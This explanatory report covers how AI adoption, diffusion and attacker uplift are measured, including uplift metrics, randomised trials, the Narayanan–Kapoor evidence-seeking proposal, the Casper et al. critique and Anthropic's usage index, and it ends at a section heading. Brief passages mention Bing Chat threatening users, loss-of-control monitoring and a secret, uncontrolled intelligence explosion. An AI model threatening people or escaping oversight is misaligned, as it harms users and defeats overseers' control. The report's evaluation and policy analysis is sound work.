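# Measuring how AI is used, how fast it spreads and how much it helps attackers

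## What adoption, diffusion and uplift mean, and why capability tests do not measure them

AI companies, universities, statistical offices and government institutes measure what AI systems can do, who uses them, how that use changes people's work, and how much the systems help someone who wants to do harm. Their methods range from exam-style tests to business surveys and laboratory experiments. The results can affect whether a company releases a model and where governments put rules and defences. Public debate often confuses these kinds of evidence, treating a high exam score as proof that AI has transformed a profession or armed a terrorist.

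### Four questions about one model

One example is Reflection AI's Beam, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical problems from virus research. Reflection AI used the 107 questions that need no images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Experts got 21.1% of the questions right and Beam got 52%. On a companion test about dangerous human pathogens, Beam and twelve other open models all scored above 48%, compared with a reference figure of 31% for expert biologists.

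Beam answers laboratory questions better than specialists do, but Reflection AI states that the virology test does not directly assess how much Beam improves a person's work in a laboratory. A test question arrives with the problem already framed, whereas a beginner whose cell culture has died has to notice that something went wrong, work out which details matter, describe them, judge the reply and carry out the remedy by hand. Even excellent advice helps little if the beginner fails at one of the other steps. The test can also underestimate how much Beam helps, because Reflection AI asked each question in a single turn and without tools, while a real user can ask follow-up questions for weeks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed tests miss the harm that emerges from such long exchanges.

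The same gap exists outside biology. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the US bar exam. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that this is weak evidence of how well the model could practise law. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of imminent AI catastrophe, say the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to the skills that lawyers use with clients and courts. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its users want to know.

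Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a technology at all, so who uses Beam, and for what, is a question about adoption. Diffusion is the wider spread of a technology through an economy or society over time. Both terms come from a literature much older than AI. Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) treated diffusion as the communication of a new idea or practice over time among the members of a social system, according to a reference entry from EBSCO. For AI, it helps to split diffusion into breadth, or how many people use the technology, and depth, or how far it has changed what they do.

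Suppose that 80 of 100 virology laboratories have tried Beam. In 70 of them, a student asks it to tidy up a protocol once a month, and in the other 10, the staff consult it before every experiment. A headline of "80% adoption" would be correct but would hide how differently the two groups use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most of them so rarely that it came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Use has had two years to grow since then, but anyone quoting a newer figure still has to say whether it measures the share of people who use AI or the share of work hours they use it for. Even counting users is hard with an open-weight model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developer of such a model does not by default see what people do with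 it.

### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

How much better a given person does with the model is called uplift: the gain in people's performance with AI over their performance with the tools they would otherwise have. Vaccaro and colleagues define it as a ratio:

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

A value of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a value of 2 means people did twice as well. The other common way to express uplift is to subtract the success rate without AI from the success rate with it. The two measures can rank the same pair of results in opposite orders, as they do with these invented numbers.

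| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio U | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points | 40 |
| Moderate | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 25 points | 250 |

If AI raises the success rate on the hard task from 1% to 5%, a newspaper could correctly report that AI makes people five times as likely to succeed, and a company could correctly reply that 95% of them still fail. Which number matters depends on the decision. The total harm to expect from AI's help is the difference between the two rates, multiplied by the number of people who try and the damage each success does. The ratio better shows how much the threat has changed, which is useful to somebody who planned defences around the old rate.

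The ratio also has a ceiling. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so if half of the people succeed without AI, U cannot exceed 2. Vaccaro and colleagues offer U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher, but no task with an unaided success rate above 20% can reach it. The same problem arose in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), where volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol, which left little room for any AI to help.

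The ratio also breaks down when nobody succeeds unaided, because it then divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues read an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has turned somebody incapable into a threat, and they want it to trigger the highest level of scrutiny. That is sensible in principle, but a small study can produce an infinite U by chance. Suppose a study compares 20 beginners with AI to 20 without, the AI is useless, and everyone has a true success rate of 2%. The unaided group will have no successes about two times in three. In more than a fifth of such studies, the unaided group will have no successes and the AI group will have at least one, so U will be infinite even though the AI didn't help.

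A subtler problem with grades is that their ratio depends on where the scale starts. Vaccaro and colleagues value the ratio because it has no units and so allows comparison between tasks, whether they are measured by accuracy, speed or a quality score. But if AI raises a plan from 2 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, U is 2. If the same grades are numbered from 1 to 11, the plan rises from 3 to 5 and U is about 1.7.

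A study that tests a single step can badly understate how much AI helps with a long project. A project with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 75% at each step, the project succeeds about 24% of the time, so an uplift of 1.5 at every step becomes an uplift of nearly 8 for the project. A single-step study can also overstate the effect if AI helps with the tested step but everyone fails at a different one. For related reasons, the laboratory study recommends measuring success at several points along a protocol. Whatever the design, the safest report gives the success rates with and without AI, so readers can work out both the ratio and the difference.

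### Why the comparison group needs the internet

A person planning an attack already has search engines, textbooks and online forums. Researchers call the additional danger from AI "marginal risk". For open models, Kapoor and colleagues defined it as the extent to which these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies such as web search.

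Measured uplift can depend heavily on what the AI is compared with. Imagine that 10% of beginners complete a task with no help, 40% with a search engine and 45% with AI. Compared with the group that had no help, U is 4.5, which looks alarming, but compared with the group that had a search engine, it is about 1.1. The larger figure includes help that a search engine already provides. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon researchers and outside specialists used the stricter comparison to assess plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the team confirmed a material gain over public tools only in the radiological field. Many evaluations still lack such a baseline,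 according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

A comparison group without AI is getting harder to provide. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants in the comparison group can use a commercial chatbot at home. Either would shrink the measured difference between the groups. A researcher can reasonably block AI tools to get a clean comparison with the internet of a few years ago, or leave them available to measure what one new model adds to the old ones.

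The second comparison can mislead when companies use it to justify a release. Reflection AI rates Beam's risk as limited partly because it sees no material expansion of the threat compared with similar open-weight models. If all thirteen models in its biology tests helped a beginner equally, each model's developer could truthfully say that it added nothing beyond the other twelve, even if they all helped much more than a search engine. A statement about marginal risk therefore means little without a stated baseline.

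### What a randomised trial adds to a log or a survey

Companies that run AI models on their own servers keep logs of what users ask. Surveys can include people missing from any one company's logs, but they rely on what respondents remember and admit. Logs and surveys are both good sources on adoption, and a well-designed survey can provide some information about depth of use. Neither can establish uplift, because neither shows how the same people would have done without AI.

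Suppose a survey finds that laboratories with Beam complete more experiments than laboratories without it. Beam may help, or well-funded laboratories, which would complete more experiments anyway, may also be the first to try new software. A randomised controlled trial deals with this by assigning people to the AI group or the comparison group by chance. The groups then differ in money, skill and enthusiasm only by luck, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise says that usage logs and one-off surveys support claims of correlation, while a claim that AI caused a change needs a design that can isolate the cause. It also objects to the word "uplift" because it presupposes that AI helps, when a trial can find that people did worse. The neutral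 term is "treatment effect", but researchers still commonly call an experiment that compares people with and without AI access an uplift study, whatever the result.

Besides the two groups, a good trial tests the AI alone on the same task, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, to see whether the human contributes anything. If a virologist working with Beam scored 50% on the virology test, the uplift over the experts' unaided 21.1% would be a factor of about 2.4. But Beam alone scored 52%, so the virologist would have done slightly better by submitting Beam's answers unchanged.

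A randomised trial can still be too small to detect an effect that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for a 95% chance of detecting such an effect. By the usual approximation, that requires roughly 470 people per group for the rise from 1% to 5%, and about 90 for the rise from 50% to 75%. In their survey, the earlier chemical and biological studies that disclosed the number of individual participants had 8 to 25 per condition. Studies this small that report "no significant difference" often had little chance of detecting one.

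Even large trials have limits. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a harmless task that resembles part of the work and hope it is similar enough for the results to apply. Because the researchers supply the AI, a trial also cannot measure how many people would have used it unprompted. Estimating the harm AI does requires that number too, so it has to come from another source.

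### Early signs and the time they give

A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes only once harm is under way. Beam's virology score may be a leading indicator. Counts of people who fall ill after an attack and records of money lost to hackers are lagging indicators. Lagging indicators are usually more certain because they record harm that has happened, but they come too late to prevent a catastrophe. A leading indicator is useful only to the extent that it predicts later events. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, treated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as a leading indicator, on the grounds that once one leading model showed a certain level of skill relevant to bioweapons, widely available models could be expected to follow.

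Vaccaro and colleagues propose making such predictions with a statistical formula that estimates uplift from scores on cheap capability tests, because trials take months and new models appear faster than that. Evaluators would keep trials for spot checks and for models whose estimated uplift crosses a threshold. Capability tests would then help measure uplift, as predictors whose accuracy has been checked. But the formula must first be fitted to a good number of comparable trials, and their list of public studies has nine entries, which use different tasks and mostly lack published data.

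Lead time is the interval between the first sign of a dangerous capability and the moment when harmful actors can use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a writer on AI policy, calls much the same interval an "adaptation buffer", meaning the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones, in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates three intervals: the lag between a closed model and an open one of similar ability, the time a given group needs to find a substitute by any route, and the time until an attack or a defence is in place. For a model like Beam, there may be no lead time. If the first worrying score appears in the report that accompanies the download, the capability becomes available on the same day as the first sign of it, and any warning had to come from earlier models.

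The lead time needed depends on the defence, and developing a vaccine takes far longer than patching software. Another article in Lawfare argues that a few weeks may have been enough for software makers such as Mozilla, which used private access to Anthropic's hacking-capable model Mythos to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them.

People who disagree about much else in AI policy want these quantities measured. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades and think its risks come mainly from how people deploy it, so they want governments to monitor deployment. They also include early warning systems among the measures worth having whatever AI turns out to be. Those who fear catastrophe need measurement because their safeguards depend on it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described "if-then commitments", under which a company must have certain protections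 in place if its model reaches a certain capability, and must delay the model if they are not ready. These commitments work only if tests reliably detect that capability. Toner, who thinks AI misuse could be catastrophic, welcomes uplift trials because they help forecast what attackers will soon be able to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* addresses a danger that involves no human attacker. It calls for monitoring signs that people are losing control of an AI system, so that somebody can intervene in time.

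## The proposal to make reducing uncertainty a goal of AI policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should collect this evidence in the last part of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They start with a dilemma, which is that a policy that guards against one danger of AI can add to another. Some people expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and want to keep powerful systems in few hands so that somebody can control them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what people will do with AI, and they think that keeping it in few hands would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. Governments have to choose a policy without knowing which danger is real.

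### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject risk probabilities

One common way to choose between policies is to calculate the expected utility of each. This means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the policy with the highest total. Suppose a licensing law for AI would cost $50 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If the chance without the law is 10%, the law prevents an expected loss of $500 billion, ten times its cost, but if the chance is 0.1%, it prevents only $5 billion, a tenth of its cost.

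Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound way to choose between such probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the record of earlier crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules and the deck. There is no record of events similar to an AI catastrophe and no precise model of one, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

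Even if people agreed on the probability, the calculation would be unreliable because the policy's effects are uncertain too. The example assumed that the licensing law halves the risk, but the law might raise the risk if it left everyone dependent on a few companies whose models could leak or fail. The result also depends on values. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can treat extinction as almost infinitely bad, and then even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this was why many scholars opposed California's AI safety bill.

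Their objection to precise numbers is strong, but they still have to judge what is likely. They describe their forecast as the "median outcome", which implies that events are about as likely to turn out more dramatic than they forecast as less. A government that refuses to put a probability on a danger still has to decide how much to spend on an early warning system, and that depends partly on how likely it thinks the danger is.

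They want governments to prefer policies that meet two conditions, instead of relying on calculation. People with very different values could accept the policy, and it would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind it proved wrong. Gathering evidence meets both conditions better than most policies do, so they propose making reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right.

### What they want governments to do

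The essay says it will describe five approaches but labels only four: funding research on risks, monitoring AI in use, telling researchers what evidence is useful, and treating evidence as a goal of every AI policy.

On funding, they complain that safety research concentrates on the harmful things models can do and neglects what happens afterwards. Their main example is a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how people who intend harm actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, draws on news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists choose to cover. It will probably include a faked video of a president but may miss a gang that uses a chatbot to write better fraudulent emails. If the number of entries doubles in a year, readers cannot tell whether harm doubled or reporters became more interested.

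In the same passage, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend evidence synthesis, which combines the results of existing studies, and adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree work on a study together. Together, these are probably the missing fifth approach, since they differ from funding more studies and do not fit under the other headings.

Research funding cannot give researchers access to data that companies keep private, so Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to monitor AI use, risks and failures through "evidence-seeking policies", with legal force where necessary. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter where they reprinted the essay, they cite three sources for their chart of such policies: their own 2023 call for transparency reports from generative AI companies, a 2020 executive order that told US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and a 2021 article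 on the US Copyright Office's expansion of security researchers' rights.

Other proposals describe how monitoring might work. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that officials start cheaply, by searching public channels for evidence of harm. Governments could then explore an ombudsman for complaints, compulsory reports of major incidents, and a combined record from the regulators of different industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, where regulators collect reports of bad reactions to drugs and can notice patterns that no single hospital would see. Such a system should work well for accidents, which most users have little reason to hide, but less well for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not report themselves and the victim of a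 fraudulent email rarely knows whether AI wrote it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to tell researchers which kinds of evidence they could act on. They cite the example of marginal risk, which several advisory bodies have said they find useful for assessing open models. Such statements help researchers decide what to study.

Finally, they want governments to consider how much any AI policy would help or hinder the gathering of evidence. A policy on open-weight models could do both, because these models let outside researchers study risks but make it harder than closed models do to monitor users. A government would still have to decide which kind of evidence it needed more.

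### Why slow diffusion makes measurement look sufficient

Much of the proposal's appeal comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden jump in their effects. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limits: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, people's early use of those products, and the changes that organisations and laws must make before society gets the full benefit. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on the essay, matches each stage with a way to measure it.

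| Stage | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies |
| Early adoption | Individuals who create simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators spread widely but barely affected productivity figures. Factory owners found that electrification alone did not save them much. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

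Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex system, made by the software company Epic, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had looked accurate in testing partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor was already treating the infection.

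If AI spreads over decades, governments have time to measure it. Suppose a statistical office needs 18 months to design a survey, run it and publish the results. By then, a change that proceeds at an even pace would be less than a tenth complete if it takes 20 years, and three quarters complete if it takes two. How fast AI is spreading is in dispute.

The slow spread of AI also makes measurement seem sufficient. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that the long chain of causes between a new capability and its effects on society offers many points at which to intervene. On this view, a government that watches the chain closely can respond to problems as they appear, without restricting AI to prevent harms that may never happen.

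Narayanan and Kapoor support this by pointing to the poor record of social forecasting. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions of what AI would look like in 2026. They call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate but those about its social effects largely wrong. They add that widely predicted harms such as election manipulation had not happened, while few people had foreseen "AI psychosis", one of the harms they link to chatbots that flatter their users. These cases favour observation over prediction for effects that build up gradually. They give less support for relying on observation when a harm arrives all at once, because the catastrophe may be the first thing anyone observes.

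### Early warning as a "no regret" policy

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use the evidence to build resilience. They take the idea from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. In practice, this means preparing for harm before it occurs so that it does less damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and consider three of them "no regret", meaning that they would help no matter what AI turns out to be. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds the capacity to make good policy, through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government. The third consists of more direct precautions, including early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, legal protection for researchers, and incentives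 for defenders to adopt AI. The fourth group, promoting competition and open models, is not "no regret" because it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend it, but cautiously.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for trying to limit who can obtain a dangerous technology. For AI, this includes licences to build powerful models, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. They also object that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If a country's main defence is that nobody else has a certain model, stealing the model's parameters removes that defence. By contrast, screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop an attacker whether the instructions came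 from a chatbot or a textbook.

Evidence is useful under either strategy. Under nonproliferation, a government can use a warning to decide when to restrict a model. Under resilience, software makers, hospitals and vaccine developers can use it to decide what to prepare for, so the warning's value depends on how quickly they can act.

Narayanan and Kapoor also plan a warning system. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says they want to expand it to identify when agents cross the capability thresholds for transformative effects in various fields. They consider crossing these thresholds necessary for such effects, but not always sufficient. Although they complain that people read too much into capability tests, their own warning system would also track capabilities. This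 is sensible because surveys and economic statistics would show the effects later.

### What the sceptics and the authors of "AI 2027" both want tracked

*AI 2027* appeared two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. In November 2025 three of its authors, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. They agreed on much of what the public should know about AI.

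Under the proposal, developers of the most advanced models would disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors would check those systems regularly during training and again at the end. Governments would employ people with the expertise to track how AI capabilities advance and spread. Information about capability trends, safety incidents and test results would reach the public quickly.

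Their most striking agreement is that governments should look out for a "secret intelligence explosion", in which a company automates its own research and its AI improves very fast without outsiders knowing. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated research would lead to superintelligence, because they expect obstacles outside the laboratory to hold it back, but they agree that rapid, secret improvement would be dangerous. No survey of users or businesses could detect it, because the new system might have no outside users, so anyone looking for it needs information from inside the company.

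The two sides still disagree about what capability tests show. Both expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and on many it already does. Narayanan and Kapoor think that an AI system could excel at a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace programmers. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that tests overstate practical usefulness, but by less than Narayanan and Kapoor think. It treats some tests of research and engineering tasks, such as RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

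*AI 2027* predicts that means of control other than alignment (training AI to behave as people intend) will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment helps but place more trust in controls outside the model.

The slow adoption seen in this year's surveys can do little to settle this argument, because both sides expect AI to spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" arrives. They use that term for systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research would help more, since *AI 2027* predicts a sharp acceleration once AI fully automates that research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other obstacles to limit it. The Asterisk article reported joint work on metrics that could tell the two futures apart in advance. Narayanan and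 Kapoor have also promoted open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long, realistic task.

### Attackers do not wait for organisations to adopt AI

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but he did not accept that its dangers would be equally manageable. He argued that AI's unexpected and dangerous abilities justified "extraordinary" government action, including restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that May in the essay "Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?" They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

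In their reply, they point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion, the best-known part of their thesis, therefore offers little reassurance about misuse. This is consistent with their guide, which had already described their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so that a reader could accept one without the other. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

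A hospital that wants to use AI may need a budget, a contract, a privacy review and staff training, while a criminal with a downloaded model needs none of these. But Kapoor and Narayanan stress that a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. A cyberattack faces fewer physical obstacles because it can happen entirely on computers.

Adoption surveys therefore provide little information about misuse. Their respondents are mostly ordinary people and legitimate businesses, and five criminals sharing one open-weight model would not change any national percentage even if they answered honestly. Detecting a growing threat takes uplift trials, capability tests and records of what attackers do. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described such records as strikingly scarce. They gave this as one example of neglected research, but it is the most important gap to fill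 for anyone worried about misuse.

Diffusion still matters for security, because most defenders are organisations and do adopt technology slowly. Suppose an AI system that finds software flaws appears in January. Criminals get an open-weight equivalent after six months, but the average hospital takes 18 months to start using such a system to protect its network, so it is exposed for a year. The slow diffusion that gives people time to adjust in the labour market therefore leaves defenders exposed for longer. Useful statistics would cover how many hospitals, schools and power companies use AI for defence, and how long they take to fix a known flaw.

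Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. They conclude that nonproliferation can gain little time and that governments should urgently invest in resilience. They are open to modest steps that give defenders a head start, such as voluntary tests before release. But the short gap also makes resilience harder to achieve. The weakly defended targets they list include schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, few of which can transform their defences in a few months, so even an accurate warning may come too late unless they have already prepared.

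Kapoor and Narayanan's answer draws on the history of computer security. For years, programs called fuzzers have searched software for flaws by bombarding it with unusual inputs, on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use them freely, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. This history gives some reason to expect defenders to catch up eventually, but it is less useful for estimating how much damage attackers could do before then.

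### The objection that demands for evidence delay action

Policymakers who wait for better evidence may act too late. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that good policy needs evidence, but argues that demanding too much before acting can make evidence harder to obtain. It places Narayanan and Kapoor in a broad group that wants compelling evidence before governments make major commitments. It quotes their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, in which they call the idea of estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI "not meaningful".

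Casper and colleagues compare this camp's language with that of earlier industry campaigns. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The paper prints both statements, with the subjects blacked out, beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's AI safety bill, and asks readers to guess which is which. It also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

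The comparison with tobacco shows that companies can use demands for proof to buy time, but not that every such demand is unreasonable. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking killed people, and the tobacco industry was disputing it. Nobody has comparable evidence on AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties.

Casper and colleagues make the stronger argument that the available evidence depends on what companies choose to record and publish, and on which harms are easy to measure. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Developers can easily check whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler prejudice is harder to measure and can survive training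 that removes the open kind.

A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and according to Casper and colleagues, those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. No AI catastrophe has happened so far. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that nobody can estimate the probability of one well enough to justify severe restrictions, while Casper and colleagues infer that the lack of past disasters is weak evidence of safety, because the record would look reassuring even if the danger were real.

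They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They argue that uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these generate the missing information. They propose 15 goals for such rules and check how far Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the UK and the US had met them.

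| Evidence-seeking goal | Fully adopted by February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Government institutes that study AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US |
| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea |
| Documents on a model's intended uses and basic facts such as its scale | EU |
| Risk assessments by developers | EU, South Korea |
| Independent risk assessments | None |
| Plans to minimise risks to society | EU |
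| Reports on use and effects after deployment | EU |
| Documents on security measures | EU |
| Documents on computing resources | None |
| Documents on shutdown procedures | None |
| Access to these documents for authorities and, in redacted form, the public | None |
| Power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers | None |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China |
| Whistleblower protection | China, EU |
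| Incident reporting | EU |

Much of this fits the proposal that Casper and colleagues seem to be criticising. Narayanan and Kapoor even credit them with the term "evidence-seeking policies". Both sides support transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor's joint article with the *AI 2027* team adds independent audits.

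They differ more over what information to collect. Most of the 15 goals would require developers to document their models, computing resources and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor want to learn more about the people who use AI, and a register of models would not show how fraud gangs use them. Casper and colleagues defend registering models above a set cost or amount of computing power, arguing that the worst result would be some unnecessary paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor expect surveillance of data centres to become impractical as training gets cheaper. If so, a register based on computing power would gradually miss more of the models that matter.

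Casper and colleagues also complain that calls for evidence are often too vague to act on. Their main target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), led by Rishi Bommasani. They find its milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, so loose that existing work may already meet them, and they criticise five of its 17 authors for not disclosing ties to industry. Narayanan later co-wrote a *Science* article on the same theme with Bommasani and others, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites it. The complaint about vagueness also applies in part to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, since its passage on research funding doesn't specify an amount or an agency. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that monitoring may require regulation, which brings them close to Casper and colleagues on the main point.

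Kapoor and Narayanan warn that demands for control over AI will escalate unless supporters say where they would stop. Casper and colleagues respond to a similar worry that their own process rules will lead to stricter ones. They argue that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information.

### What governments have adopted

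Casper and colleagues found that, as of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and the United States only one, with its AI Safety Institute. They were unsure whether the institute would survive the change of president.

By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people on both sides of the debate supported all three. They mention a letter in which members of Congress urged the government to coordinate better on software flaws found by AI, but it contained only recommendations. Some American states had already passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents.

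Kapoor and Narayanan blame the government's weakness at ordinary policymaking. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. They consider two private efforts important but insufficient: Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos so they can secure their software, and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants. They want investment that also reaches schools, hospitals and small businesses that cannot defend themselves.

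## The Anthropic Economic Index and other counts drawn from company logs

AI companies' logs already hold much of the evidence on use that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect. Anthropic has published statistics from its logs since 2025 in the Anthropic Economic Index, and OpenAI publishes a similar series about ChatGPT. These usage indices are detailed and appear quickly, but each covers only one company's customers, and that company decides what to count and publish.

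### How a conversation becomes a percentage

Suppose a graduate student in Ohio asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, why a cell culture died. After eight questions, the student has a likely cause and a plan for the next attempt.

For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) took a random sample of one million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer service, between November 13 and 20, 2025. It took another million records from its API, which customers' own software uses to send requests to Claude. An API record holds a single request and its reply, so eight questions that form one conversation on Claude.ai could appear in the API sample as eight unrelated records.

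Next, a Claude model reads the transcript and answers a fixed set of questions about it, including which task it matches in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. The student's conversation might fit a microbiologist's task or a tutor's, and the model has to choose one. Software estimates the student's location from the internet address, groups the conversation with others that have the same labels, and discards any group too small to keep the people in it anonymous. In the January edition, a group such as one task in one country needed at least 15 conversations and five accounts.

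Anthropic publishes its results as percentages. It found more than 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. The most common, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6%.

The index can also pick up uses that no official list contains. Claude summarises each conversation in a sentence, software groups similar sentences, and Claude names each group. In the January edition, each group needed at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

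According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from grouped data of this kind. They could not, though they did trace one group to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect people better but also hide more of the rare uses.

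### The five measures introduced in January 2026

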